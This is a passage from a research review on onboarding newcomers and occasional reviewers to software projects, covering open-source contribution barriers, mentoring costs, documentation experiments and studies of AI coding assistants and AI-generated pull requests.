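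Dagenais and colleagues saw experienced developers, not only beginners, fail to ask for help in time. Experience may make developers less afraid of looking incompetent, but they still don't know how long a problem should take on an unfamiliar project. Reviewers have even more trouble knowing when they need help, because they may never find out that a change they approved was bad, while a developer who can't get a program to run at least knows that something is wrong.

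Sim and Holt studied four newcomers and found seven patterns in four categories. The newcomers were new to both the company and the project, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. According to Mehrotra and Berry's summary, problems with administration and the environment were a major frustration, and newcomers' first tasks were often open-ended. Mentoring worked but took up much of the mentor's time. The administrative problems come mainly from joining a company, but developers who had worked at IBM for years also had trouble with their environment.

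### What small samples can show

Hutton (2008), in *An Empirical Investigation of Issues Relating to Software Immigrants*, reviewed the literature and found little empirical work on the people who maintain software. That helps explain why researchers still cite a study of four newcomers. A sample that small can easily miss a common problem. If a difficulty affects one newcomer in five, there is about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) that none of four randomly chosen newcomers has it. With 18 newcomers the chance falls to 2 per cent, but a sample of that size would still miss a difficulty that affects one in twenty about 40 per cent of the time.

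The IBM participants were not a random sample, and all of them worked in agile teams, which plan and deliver in short cycles. The researchers took their findings back to seven participants and asked them for concrete examples. All seven agreed with the findings, so the researchers are unlikely to have misunderstood people, but this doesn't show that the three factors caused anyone to succeed. In their later study at Microsoft, Ju and colleagues also surveyed 189 developers and 37 managers to see whether their interview findings held more widely.

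Interviewing more people would not solve another problem, which is that people can describe only the gaps in their knowledge that they eventually noticed. Someone who broke a rule without ever finding out cannot report it, so these studies probably understate how often newcomers lack the reasons behind the code. Interviews are better evidence that a kind of knowledge exists, and of how lacking it causes trouble, than of how much each kind matters.

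### The parts of project context

Together, the interviews and recorded sessions support dividing project context into eight parts. A developer can bring much of the domain knowledge, and skill with common technologies, from earlier work, but has to learn the rest mostly from the project itself.

- Architecture: the main components and how they fit together, such as which ones use invoice totals.
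- Low-level design and runtime behaviour: how a component works inside and what it does when the program runs, such as whether it rounds each line or only the total.
- Reasons behind the code: why earlier developers made it this way, such as a tax office's rounding rule.
- Conventions and planned changes: which coding habits still apply, and which code is temporary or due for removal.
- Subject domain: the field that the software serves, and how this project applies its rules.
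- Tools and environment: what a developer needs in order to build, run and test the program.
- Work process: the steps and checks between a task and a release, and how close the next release is.
- Who knows what: who looks after each part, who can answer a question about it, and whose work depends on it.

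## What stops newcomers to open source projects?

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of an open source project, and many of these projects depend on volunteers. Nobody hires the newcomers, so they have no manager to choose their first task. They usually have to learn about the project on their own, and they can leave at any time. *Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) points out that many never intend to stay. A professional developer may want to fix one bug in a program they use, and a student may need a single contribution for a course. Much of the research on barriers therefore examines what keeps people from getting a first change accepted, rather than how long they take to match the output of established members.

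One-time contributors, like occasional reviewers, may spend only a few hours or days with the code and haven't followed the discussions behind it. But contributors choose what to change, often because they ran into the problem themselves, and a maintainer then checks their work. If they misunderstand the code, their pull request will probably be rejected. A reviewer's mistake can reach users, because the reviewer has to judge a change that someone else chose and may be the only person who checks it.

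### Fifteen barriers in five groups

Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers*, looked for evidence of what hinders a first code contribution. Of the 333 papers they considered, 20 qualified. The researchers sorted the problems in them into 15 barriers, which form five groups:

| Group | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | A newcomer's question gets a rude reply, or none | 12 |
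| Previous knowledge | The newcomer doesn't know the subject domain | 7 |
| Finding a way to start | Members tell the newcomer to pick a task but suggest none | 5 |
| Documentation | The list of open tasks includes a feature that already exists | 4 |
| Technical hurdles | The program won't build until the newcomer repairs its configuration | 4 |

These numbers come from counting the studies listed under each barrier. The review's own totals are higher for some groups, and its abstract gives 15 for social interaction.

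Social interaction ranks first partly because of where researchers looked. Twelve of the 20 studies used mailing list archives, where an unanswered question stays visible for years. Someone who fails to build the program and gives up without writing to anyone leaves no trace there. Only one study documented trouble setting up a workspace, although such trouble had delayed some of the IBM newcomers by weeks. Most of the projects were also large and more than five years old, so the review has little evidence on small or young ones.

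### Asking people instead of reading archives

For their 2015 study, Steinmacher and colleagues combined the literature with feedback from nine students, 24 answers to a question sent to open source developers, and interviews with 36 developers from 14 projects. They identified 58 barriers, 45 technical and 13 social. Technical barriers now outnumbered social ones, but this doesn't mean they affected three times as many people, because the count depends on how finely researchers divide problems, such as those with workspaces, into separate barriers.

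The model sorts the barriers into six groups. Newcomers' orientation includes difficulty finding a mentor, and newcomers' characteristics include shyness and poor English. Reception issues include answers that arrive a week late. Cultural differences include messages that seem rude to people from another country. One Brazilian newcomer, for example, attributed a colleague's rudeness to German directness. Documentation problems include having too much to read, and technical hurdles range from setting up a workspace to submitting the finished change.

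The barriers on such a list depend on whom the researchers ask. Experienced members complained that newcomers sent unclear messages or failed to thank people for answers, but no newcomer described their own communication as a problem. In *An Exploratory Study on the Evidence of Hackathons' Role*, Mahmoud, Nolte and Pfahl (2023) used later papers to add a category for personal difficulties, including newcomers' fear of being judged and mentors' trouble handling many people at once.

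People who gave up are especially hard to reach. Only six of the 36 interviewees had given up, while 16 were newcomers who had succeeded. The researchers recruited mainly through mailing lists and forums, which people tend to stop reading once they lose interest in a project.

### Delayed or driven away

A barrier that only delays an employee can drive a volunteer away, partly because the volunteer has less at stake. The IBM newcomers put up with the wait for a working environment because it was their job, but a volunteer who loses a weekend to build errors can leave the project.

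Poor reception is the barrier studies most often link to newcomers leaving, but the evidence conflicts. According to the literature review, 29 people who got no reply to their first message to the Freenet project never appeared on its developer list again. On the Hadoop project, newcomers whose messages went unanswered were no more likely to leave than those who got a reply. Yet six of 13 Hadoop dropouts who had meant to contribute mentioned how the community had received them, so a bad answer may do more harm than none. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a vague question is less likely to get a reply and the person who asked it may have been less committed from the start.

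Lack of direction can also drive people away. One interviewee who had given up told Steinmacher and colleagues that "some basic handholding would have helped". *Understanding and Supporting the Choice of an Appropriate Task to Start with* reports that people from seven projects, including some who gave up, described difficulty finding a first task.

Outdated documentation and broken builds seem to delay newcomers more than stop them, at least those with a reason to persist. Social barriers can also cause delays. One student never got an answer to a forum post and put a lot of effort into work others were already doing.

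Almost all of this research counts how many studies or people mention a barrier rather than measuring the hours lost to it. A problem that delays ten people by an hour each therefore ranks above one that delays a single person by three weeks, though the three-week problem matters more to an occasional reviewer with two days to spend.

### A portal that helped people start

The researchers also built a web portal, FLOSScoach, to lower the barriers. It gathers what a project already offers newcomers, such as instructions, links to documentation and a list of easy tasks, and adds a step-by-step guide and a template for a first message. In *Overcoming Open Source Project Entry Barriers with a Portal for Newcomers*, Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues tested it on 65 students at two Brazilian universities, who had a month to contribute code to an open source project as graded coursework. The researchers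 matched students to projects by programming language, ranked the students by experience and assigned them alternately to work with or without the portal. The students kept diaries and rated their confidence before and after.

Students without the portal described uncertainty about how to start in 12 of the 19 diaries analysed. None of the 24 students with the portal reported feeling lost. One student without it spent about a third of the available time on the wrong codebase before a colleague noticed. Confidence fell significantly in the group without the portal and did not change significantly in the other.

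The portal did not lower the technical barriers, which is unsurprising because it offered links and search tools but nothing new for working with the code itself. Later onboarding tools have also focused mostly on process. Students in both groups struggled to set up a workspace, understand how the code was organised and find the part they had to change. These problems were the main reason most students did not finish within the month.

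The comparison is less reliable than the assignment of students suggests, because the researchers left out 15 of the 34 students without the portal and seven of the 31 with it. Most of them were left out because they wrote too few diary entries, skipped the final questionnaire or did not contribute code. If they were the students who struggled most, the group without the portal looks better than it was. But three of the seven left out of the portal group never used the portal, and excluding them may make it look more helpful than it was. The diaries also counted towards a grade, so the test can't show whether the portal would keep a volunteer from leaving.

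The FLOSScoach portal helped newcomers mostly with finding a task and learning how to submit code. A reviewer whom a maintainer asks to check a particular pull request doesn't need to do either. The reviewer still has to find the relevant code and understand how it fits together, and the portal made no clear difference there.

### How many get as far as a pull request

In *Newcomer OSS-Candidates* (2021), Rehman, Wang and colleagues studied people who were new to GitHub and wanted to contribute to an open source project but had never done so. They found 171 of them through a community that helps beginners practise a first contribution, and tracked 166. They report that 49 per cent "onboarded" but also that 30 per cent "eventually onboarded".

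The two figures measure different stages of contributing. To contribute on GitHub, a newcomer usually makes a personal copy of the project, changes the copy, and then sends a pull request to the original. The 49 per cent, or 81 people, had started this process, and some of them had only made a copy. The 30 per cent had sent a pull request to the original project. The 49 per cent figure is close to the looser definition in the study's plan, *Newcomer Candidate* (Rehman, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which would have counted anyone with at least one project on a list of properly engineered software.

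It is unclear whether the 30 per cent who sent a pull request are a share of all the candidates or only of the 81 who had started. The abstract refers to all the candidates, which would mean about 50 people. But the detailed results list the figure under the 81, next to 51 per cent who only made a copy and 22 per cent who changed their copy. These add up to 103 per cent, which would fit shares of the 81 with a little overlap. In that case, only about 24 people, or 15 per cent of all those tracked, sent a pull request. The true number could be higher, because the list of projects was old and may have missed newer ones. The number whose work a project accepted could be lower, because sending a pull request was enough to count.

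In a follow-up survey, 19 of 27 respondents (70 per cent) said they had contributed. People who succeeded were probably more willing to answer, so the tracked figures are more reliable. When Rehman and colleagues asked the 27 about the five groups of barriers from the literature review, 22 agreed that finding a way to start was a barrier and 18 agreed that technical hurdles were. Respondents were most divided on social interaction, even though it was supported by the most studies.

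### When AI writes the first contribution

Some barriers used to work as filters. A working change was evidence that a newcomer had studied the code, and research cited in the literature review found that newcomers who arrived with one were more likely to join than those who only expressed interest. That evidence is now weaker because AI tools let someone who knows almost nothing about a project produce a plausible change in minutes.

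*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million pull requests to 294 widely used projects and compared results for 2025 with a forecast based on 2023 and 2024. The acceptance rate for pull requests from one-time contributors was about nine percentage points below the forecast, a relative drop of 18 per cent. These figures imply that projects accepted roughly 41 per cent of such pull requests instead of 50.

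One-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the roughly 520 additional pull requests a week across all 294 projects in 2025, although the title likens AI contributions to an attack that floods a server with requests. Acceptance of one-time contributors' changes may have fallen because the changes were worse, because maintainers had become more suspicious, or because regular contributors were taking up more of the maintainers' time. The forecast can't separate these explanations, and it attributes to AI anything else that changed in 2025.

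Maintainers' accounts suggest that some have lost the will to teach. One wrote on a mailing list for open source mentors that they used to enjoy reviewing flawed first attempts that showed a real effort to learn, but that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots". Another used to be able to tell from a newcomer's code what the person was confused about, but found that AI tools now hid this. That makes it harder to help even newcomers who want to learn.

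Unwanted contributions rose sharply in 2026. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. They found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level through July. Two projects received 42 per cent of the total, but the search missed any project that rejects such work without marking it in a label or title.

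Projects accepted only 11 of the 1,786 marked contributions. Maintainers gave no reason for marking 439 of them, and for another 117, their only reason was that the work looked AI-generated. Some of those authors may have been beginners who wrote the code themselves, and they would have learned nothing from the rejection. Only about 4 per cent of authors protested, but that doesn't show the maintainers were right.

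Other pull requests were rejected because their contributors lacked project context. In 46 cases, maintainers objected that a change fixed a problem that never occurs in practice or added a feature nobody had discussed. One pull request "corrected" code that was written that way on purpose, like the intentional bug at IBM.

Projects are responding with new barriers. Raskin and colleagues report that one project now bars generative AI from first contributions. Of the 229 open source practitioners Afroz and colleagues surveyed, 73 per cent said they were likely to tighten automatic checks, and 67 per cent said they were likely to make contributors show that they understand what they submit. Only 34 per cent said they were likely to bring in more people to sort and review contributions. Asking contributors to explain their changes would restore some of the evidence of understanding that a working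 change used to provide, although they can have an AI tool write the explanation too.

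## Does mentoring shorten ramp-up, and what does it cost?

Most newcomers who have had a mentor say it helped. In Ju and colleagues' interviews at Microsoft, 14 of the 18 developers who had a mentor or "onboarding buddy" found them helpful, and people without one thought they would have done better with one. Mentors helped set up environments, introduced newcomers to the team and answered questions they thought too "dumb" to ask anyone else. But newcomers can't know how their first months would have gone otherwise. Studies that compare mentored and unmentored newcomers mostly measure commits, finished tasks or how many months people stayed, which are only indirect evidence about ramp-up time.

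### More commits while the mentor is there

In 2013 a programme run by Facebook with Stanford University placed about 120 students in nine open source projects, each with an experienced developer as mentor. *The Role of Mentoring and Project Characteristics for Onboarding* (Fagerholm, Guinea and colleagues, 2014) reports on the students in four of the projects, including the web framework Ruby on Rails. The programme began with a three-day event in California, where the mentors introduced the code, tools and procedures. Back at their home universities, the students worked in teams while the mentors found them small first tasks, explained the architecture and reviewed their code.

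The comparison group was a random sample of developers who had joined the same projects on their own, excluding the most active core developers. Over 16 weeks the students made 98 commits, about 2.3 times the comparison group's 42. The ratio was between 2.2 and 2.4 in all four projects, although the researchers call it "about three times". Their preliminary analysis, *Onboarding in Open Source Software Projects* (2013), also reported roughly three times more activity, but it covered 12 weeks and apparently counted discussion as well as code.

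Mentoring is only one possible reason for the gap. The universities had selected the students, who were doing the work as part of their studies, whereas some of the volunteers may have wanted to fix a single bug and leave. The students also had teammates and three days of training, so the researchers couldn't separate the mentor's effect from that of the rest of the programme. The researchers don't give the size of the comparison group, and the totals are comparable only if the two groups were about the same size. The design favoured the volunteers in one way, because everyone in their group had made at least one commit and the researchers started counting a week before it, while the students' 16 weeks began with the programme.

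The difference was statistically significant, but the test appears to compare the two groups' weekly figures, so it shows only that these students were ahead fairly consistently from week to week. It doesn't show that other students would be. The totals are also small. Each project had two teams of four to eight students, so if the totals cover every student, the average student made between one and a half and three commits in four months, which is too few to show when anyone would have matched an established member.

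### Half as likely to stay

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, ran programmes that gave newcomers easy "first bugs" and mentors. In slides for Mozilla's developers, Matthews asked them to prepare a mentored bug with a clear description, links to the relevant documentation and code, and the steps needed for the fix. The bug could be difficult but should not be urgent. In *Do Onboarding Programs Work?*, Labuschagne and Holmes (2015) found that newcomers who came through such programmes were half as likely to become long-term contributors as those who did not. The programmes were also expensive to staff, though the newcomers who succeeded valued them.

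This result is compatible with the one from Facebook's programme because the studies measured different things. Fagerholm and colleagues counted commits while the mentors were still helping and did not check who stayed afterwards. Selection probably also made mentoring look better at Facebook and worse at Mozilla. Facebook's programme took students who had passed an admission process and had a course to complete. Mozilla's programmes attracted people who wanted help getting started, while the most determined newcomers could manage without them.

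A mentoring programme can increase the number of long-term contributors even if its participants are less likely to stay than people who join unaided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people join a project unaided and 20 of them stay. A programme then brings in another 100, and 10 of them stay. If none of the participants would have joined otherwise, the project gains 10 long-term contributors. If all of them would have joined anyway and 20 would have stayed, the project has 10 fewer than it would have had without the programme. The retention rates are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether Mozilla gained or lost contributors.

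In *Same Project, Different Start*, Ouf and Guizani (2026) tried to make the groups more alike by pairing 2,001 newcomers who had joined through events with 2,001 who had joined the same projects independently. Some events, such as Google Summer of Code, provide a mentor for about three months. Others, such as Hacktoberfest, reward contributions but assign no mentor. Event participants stayed for a median of 8.2 months, compared with 4.8 months for those who joined independently. Ouf and Guizani defined core contributors as the smallest group responsible for 80 per cent of a project's commits. Of the mentored participants, 14.0 per cent became core contributors, compared with 10.6 per cent of participants in events without mentors.

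Mentored participants nevertheless stayed for a median of only 5.9 months, compared with 9.8 for participants in unmentored events. The 9.8-month median includes only people who carried on after their event, while the 5.9-month median includes every mentored participant. Ouf and Guizani acknowledge that this difference explains part of the gap, and it could explain most of it. They also suggest that mentored newcomers come to depend on their mentors and drift away when the programme ends.

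The study's closest measure of ramp-up time is how long people took to become core contributors. Among those who did, the median was 7.5 months for event participants and 9.0 months for people who had joined independently. However, this comparison combines events with and without mentors. Ouf and Guizani also matched people with similar commit counts. If mentoring leads people to make more commits, this matching hides much of that benefit.

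### Two comments from an expert

Most help in open source is much less formal than a three-month programme. On GitHub, maintainers can label issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and planned work) as "good first issues" for beginners. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, examined 48,402 closed good first issues. They counted the top 20 per cent of a project's contributors in the previous year as experts, and anyone with fewer than three commits as a newcomer.

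Experts commented on about 70 per cent of the issues, but only 44 per cent had comments from both an expert and a newcomer, so the higher figure overstates how often newcomers got help. Typically, one expert wrote two comments on an issue. Where experts took part, half of their first replies came within 8.5 hours of a newcomer's comment, but one in ten took more than 56 days.

The researchers read 43 of the longer discussions to see how experts helped newcomers. Experts explained what an issue was asking for, pointed to the files that needed changing, suggested code to imitate, commented on drafts line by line and gave instructions for testing. Much of this help provided project context that a skilled programmer from outside would also lack. In a small survey, newcomers and experts both rated explaining the issue and pointing out errors as very important.

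Tan and colleagues compared 1,020 issues solved by newcomers with 1,020 solved by experienced developers to see whether help was associated with success. Expert involvement had a coefficient of 0.71 in their model, which they interpret as a 71 per cent increase in success. The model is probably a logistic regression, because the outcome is yes-or-no. If so, the coefficient is a difference in log-odds, and the odds that a newcomer had solved the issue were about twice as high when an expert was involved (e^0.71 ≈ 2).

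That doubling doesn't account for the model's coefficient of −0.41 on the logarithm of the number of expert comments. If the researchers added one to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the usual two comments reduce the odds ratio to e^(0.71 − 0.41 ln 3) ≈ 1.3, and with five comments the advantage disappears. This is probably because difficult issues need longer discussions and newcomers are less able to solve them, rather than because advice becomes harmful after the fourth comment.

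Newcomers who had help were again less likely to stay. Newcomers solved 1,020 issues, and in 524 cases the newcomer later contributed again. The odds of contributing again were about half as high when an expert had been involved (e^−0.74 ≈ 0.48). Tan and colleagues suspect that people who manage without help are more able and motivated. Their model explains little of the variation in who stays, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

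More recent work suggests that the content of the help matters. *The First Issue Matters* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 45,865 issues that newcomers had solved as their first contribution to a project. A moderate amount of discussion before coding began made newcomers more likely to contribute again, especially when project members took part. More positive comments made them less likely to do so, even though the people Tan and colleagues surveyed considered a warm welcome very important. Perhaps friendly comments are common where nobody has anything technical to add. Issues written by highly experienced contributors could also be harder for newcomers to use, because those contributors left assumptions unstated. The study adjusted for observed differences between newcomers, including previous open source experience, but differences in motivation may still explain some of the results.

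### First tasks and the help they require

At a company, a manager usually decides what a newcomer works on, and this affects how much help the newcomer needs. From their interviews, Ju and colleagues identified three strategies:

| Strategy | Interviewees | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-Complex: easy tasks first, then harder ones | 12 managers, 14 developers | Finishing tasks early builds confidence | Newcomers soon outgrow the easy tasks |
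| Priority-First: whatever the team needs most | 2 managers, 12 developers | The newcomer does valuable work immediately | Hard, urgent tasks can destroy confidence |
| Exploration-Based: a loosely defined task, sometimes outside the main product | 1 manager, 6 developers | Freedom to learn, often with little time pressure | Newcomers may deliver nothing for a long time and feel they are falling behind |

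One manager who used Simple-Complex gave newcomers simple bugs or configuration changes in the first week, then small features for two or three weeks. The newcomers then spent three to nine months becoming expert in one area. Priority-First was harder for developers. Eight of the 12 who started this way described their tasks as challenging, and one had no confidence at all when working on an urgent task. Another enjoyed it because the whole team was too busy to mind mistakes. Exploration-Based suited new teams, where everyone was learning together, and experienced developers who could define vague tasks themselves.

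In the follow-up surveys, the three strategies covered 96 per cent of developers' experiences. About 86 per cent of managers said they used Simple-Complex for junior developers, but only 49 per cent for senior ones. In the interviews, 12 of 15 managers described Simple-Complex, but only 14 of 32 developers had experienced it, so managers may intend a gentler start than newcomers get. However, the two groups did not necessarily come from the same teams, so the mismatch could be accidental.

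The strategies require different amounts of other people's time, but Ju and colleagues did not measure how quickly people ramped up under each one. With Simple-Complex, someone has to find suitable tasks and explain them. Both managers who used Priority-First had newcomers work alongside an experienced developer, at least at first. A reviewer judging whatever an AI agent has just produced is in much the same position as a Priority-First newcomer and may need a maintainer's help for the same reason.

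### Asking for help from a distance

Having a mentor doesn't help much if the newcomer is reluctant to ask questions. In *Please Turn Your Cameras On*, Rodeghero, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 267 developers who had joined Microsoft between January and June 2020 and were working from home. Of the 223 who answered the question about mentors, 151 had one. Several respondents disliked interrupting colleagues they hardly knew. One asked for less help than usual because they didn't run into colleagues by chance and disliked asking small, half-formed questions online. Another had to redo work after misunderstandings and then progressed more slowly.

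Rodeghero and colleagues recommend giving a remote newcomer two helpers. A technical mentor from the same team answers questions about the code, while an onboarding buddy from a neighbouring team introduces people and discusses problems the newcomer may not want to raise with close colleagues. They also recommend making mentoring a normal part of the mentor's job, so that newcomers worry less about asking for help. These recommendations are based on what respondents said, and the study did not test whether newcomers with mentors ramped up sooner. Most respondents thought their difficulties were definitely or probably specific to the pandemic, but newcomers are probably reluctant to interrupt strangers at other times too. An occasional reviewer who works remotely has even less chance to get to know the people they need to ask.

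### What helping costs the helper

Hardly anyone has measured mentors' time directly. Brooks's month of training was only an assumption, and Fagerholm and colleagues call mentoring a significant investment of time and effort without giving hours. The best figures come from research on where people sit. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024. When the offices closed in 2020, teams that had sat together lost more contact than teams already spread across different places. The study compared how much each kind of team changed, which removes effects the pandemic had on both. It repeated the comparison when the company ordered people back to the office in 2022 and 2023.

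Sitting near teammates increased feedback on code by 18.3 per cent and improved the code's quality. Younger and newer engineers gained the most, while experienced engineers wrote less code. In an earlier version of the paper, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) reported that both the gains from mentoring junior engineers and the losses were greater for women. That year they estimated that senior engineers lost 21 per cent of their coding output.

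If these senior engineers spend 25 to 30 per cent of their day writing, testing and debugging code, as the average Microsoft developer does, then writing 21 per cent less code represents only 25 to 30 minutes a day. Helping could take more time than that if it also displaces other work, or less if some of the lost coding time goes on ordinary conversation.

### When mentoring pays for itself

Whether mentoring is worth the mentor's time depends heavily on how long the newcomer stays. Suppose a newcomer's output rises steadily from zero to an established member's level over 24 weeks without a mentor, or 16 weeks with one. Suppose also that the mentor spends five hours a week for those 16 weeks, and that an hour of the mentor's time is worth as much as an hour of an established member's. The mentor then spends 80 hours, or two 40-hour weeks. These numbers are invented, and the eight weeks saved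 are more than any of the studies above has shown.

A steady rise over 24 weeks loses the equivalent of 12 weeks of full output, and one over 16 weeks loses 8. Mentoring therefore gains four weeks of output for two weeks of the mentor's time, but only if the newcomer stays long enough:

| Newcomer leaves after | Extra output, in weeks | Mentor's time, in weeks | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
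| 12 weeks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 16 weeks | 2.7 | 2.0 | +0.7 |
| 24 weeks or more | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |

Mentoring someone who leaves within 12 weeks is a net loss. If the mentor instead puts in all 80 hours during the first eight weeks, and the newcomer's progress is the same, mentoring takes about 14 weeks to break even. If an hour of the mentor's time is worth two of an ordinary member's, mentoring at best breaks even, however long the newcomer stays. The calculation leaves out better code, avoided mistakes and any mentoring the newcomer later does, all of which would make mentoring more worthwhile.

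Mentors therefore have good reason to choose newcomers who will stay, but it is hard to tell early on who will. Ouf and Guizani found that newcomers who were steadily active throughout their first 12 weeks stayed for a median of 13 months, against 8 for those whose early burst of activity faded. By the end of those 12 weeks, the mentor in the example has already spent 60 hours. AI tools make the choice harder because clean code and quick replies are now weaker evidence that someone has spent time learning the project, as a speaker from GitHub points out in *The Synthetic Senior*, a 2026 talk on mentoring in free software.

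An occasional reviewer who works two days a quarter would take seven and a half years to reach the 12-week break-even point, so a maintainer should not mentor one in the hope of gaining another full member of the team. Answering the reviewer's question about a particular change is a much better use of the maintainer's time. It may take only a few minutes, like the two comments on a typical good first issue, and can prevent a bad approval the same day.

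## Do documentation and AI assistants shorten ramp-up?

Newcomers at both Microsoft and Google complained about missing or poor documentation, but their complaints don't measure how much time better documentation would have saved. Researchers have tested this by giving developers similar tasks with different documents. In these studies, good documentation improved the developers' work more reliably than it saved time.

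### Better work, but not always faster

Several of these experiments use diagrams in UML, a standard notation for drawing a program's parts and how they interact. *The impact of UML documentation on software maintenance* (2006) reports that such diagrams could make changes more correct and better designed if the task was complex and the developers had got past a learning curve. The diagrams did not appear to save time. On simpler tasks, keeping them up to date could take a lot of time compared with the likely benefit.

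*An Explanation of Software Architecture Explanations* (2025) summarises two controlled experiments with documentation that listed design decisions and the reasons for them. Readers understood the architecture significantly better but did not finish their tasks any sooner. The gain in understanding is encouraging for reviewers, because the reasons for decisions are the hardest part of a project's context to work out from the code.

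In an older experiment, from 1997, Tryggeseth found that developers with documentation took about 20 per cent less time to understand how to make a change. According to HCI, a consultancy that argues for spending on documentation, they also scored higher on a standardised test of understanding and designed the change better. Without documentation, good and bad programmers did equally poor work. HCI concludes that without documentation, spending money on the best people is a waste, but that is a strong claim to base on one experiment. If the result holds more widely, a reviewer's general skill may help little until someone supplies the context.

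Documentation can slow developers down on very small tasks. A blog post, *performance impact of comments on tasks taking a few minutes* (2021), analyses an experiment in which the average task took 205 seconds. Documentation comments, which typically describe what a piece of code is for, slowed people down by about 30 seconds, or 15 per cent. Comments on how the code worked made no difference compared with no comments. Reading comments takes time, and such a short task leaves little chance to make it up.

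These experiments measured performance on single tasks, so they can't show how much sooner a newcomer would match established colleagues. For a reviewer, the quality of the work matters more than the time it takes, since approving a bad change quickly has no value.

### When documents go out of date

Leotta, Ricca and colleagues (2013), in *A Pilot Experiment to Quantify the Effect of Documentation Accuracy*, tested the effect of outdated diagrams. Twenty-one bachelor's students each made four changes to each of two Java programs, of 14,000 and 17,000 lines. They had fairly recent diagrams for one program and older diagrams for the other. With the recent diagrams, they correctly completed 15 per cent more tasks per minute, or roughly one every 22 minutes instead of every 25.

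The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for a benefit. A test that also allowed for harm would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the last of the four tasks showed a significant difference on its own, and on two of the others the students did slightly worse on average with the recent diagrams. The recent diagrams were also far from accurate. For one program, only 28 of the 43 classes (the building blocks of a Java program) they showed existed in the code, compared with 11 of 30 in the older diagrams. A bigger gap in accuracy might have had a bigger effect.

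Every student had some diagrams, so the experiment can't show when outdated diagrams become worse than none. Newcomers at IBM valued old descriptions of the low-level design, but these are riskier for reviewers. A developer who follows an outdated description will often get an error, while a reviewer may approve a change that matches the description but breaks the program.

Seeing the code seems to matter more than how a document is laid out. Ernst and Robillard (2023), in *A Study of Documentation for Software Architecture*, gave 65 students 75 minutes to answer questions about JetUML, a diagram editor with about 10,000 lines of code. Some students had a description with headings and lists, and the others had an essay of about 1,000 words with the same content. The format made no significant difference. Students who had already looked at the source code gave better answers. On harder questions,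 such as how to add a new type of diagram, students who used the code to find the answer also did better.

The students were not randomly assigned to see the code, so those who had seen it may also have been more experienced or more interested. Still, the result suggests that occasional reviewers should spend some of their preparation time reading the code, not only a document about it.

JetUML's developer wrote both descriptions, and many projects have nothing as good. The IBM teams, for example, often wrote down little about how the code worked internally or why it was written that way. Some of this knowledge may be better passed on in person. *An Explanation of Software Architecture Explanations* also summarises work by Unphon and Dittrich, who warn that people may not use architecture documents, especially if the documents replace feedback from ongoing development.

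### Tools built for newcomers

In *Onboarding in Software Product Lines*, Azanza, Irastorza and colleagues (2021) warn that giving newcomers every available document overloads them. They propose a concept map, a diagram of a project's main ideas with links to the relevant code and documents, which newcomers explore at their own pace. Their example is small for its kind, but mastering it still means understanding more than a hundred concepts and how they depend on each other. The researchers tried the map only in a pilot study.

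For *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding*, Padoan, de Souza Santos and Medeiros (2024) surveyed 41 practitioners and interviewed seven of them. They found that teams did not systematically use software visualisation tools when bringing in new members, partly because they didn't know what the tools could do.

*Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (Santos, Felizardo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of software meant to help newcomers. Most of the tools recommend things such as projects, tasks, mentors or relevant files. Together, the tools address only 18 of the 58 barriers that Steinmacher and colleagues identified. Only the FLOSScoach portal tackled missing documentation, and only Hipikat, a tool from 2003, helped newcomers find the code and old records relevant to a particular bug.

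Even 18 is a generous count, because it includes barriers that a tool could plausibly lower, whether or not anyone has shown that it does. Ten of the studies tested their software without human participants, and four did not evaluate their tool at all. But the 40 remaining barriers may not cause most of newcomers' trouble. Some matter much less than others, and some, such as shyness, are hard to fix with software.

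Santos and colleagues searched the literature in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so their review predates nearly all research on AI assistants that can explain code. The three chatbots it covers helped newcomers find projects or tasks.

### AI assistants in an unfamiliar codebase

An AI assistant can read undocumented code and answer questions about it at any hour. An assistant with access to old bug reports could find the reason for the accounting program's rounding rule if someone recorded it there, but not if the reason is only in a colleague's memory.

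Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, tested whether people who use an assistant also understand the code. Fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions. With Copilot they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2, and finished the first part of the work in about 11 minutes instead of 21. But they correctly answered 48 per cent of questions about the code with Copilot and 52 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with ten undergraduates, Copilot also made students faster and their code more correct (*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, 2025).

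Everyone in the later study used Copilot second, so some of the gain in speed may come from practice with the application. Practice should also have improved their understanding, so the lack of improvement is stronger evidence that Copilot didn't help with it. But tiredness could have cancelled out the benefit of practice, and a study of 15 people could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

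One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. Ten of the 15 students said Copilot had not helped them understand the application. But their task encouraged them to use it to write code, so the result may not apply to someone who asks only for explanations.

The students who understood the code better went back to look at it after making a change 4.7 times as often as those who understood it less. They spent 8 per cent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24 per cent for the others. Checking the code may build understanding, or better programmers may check more.

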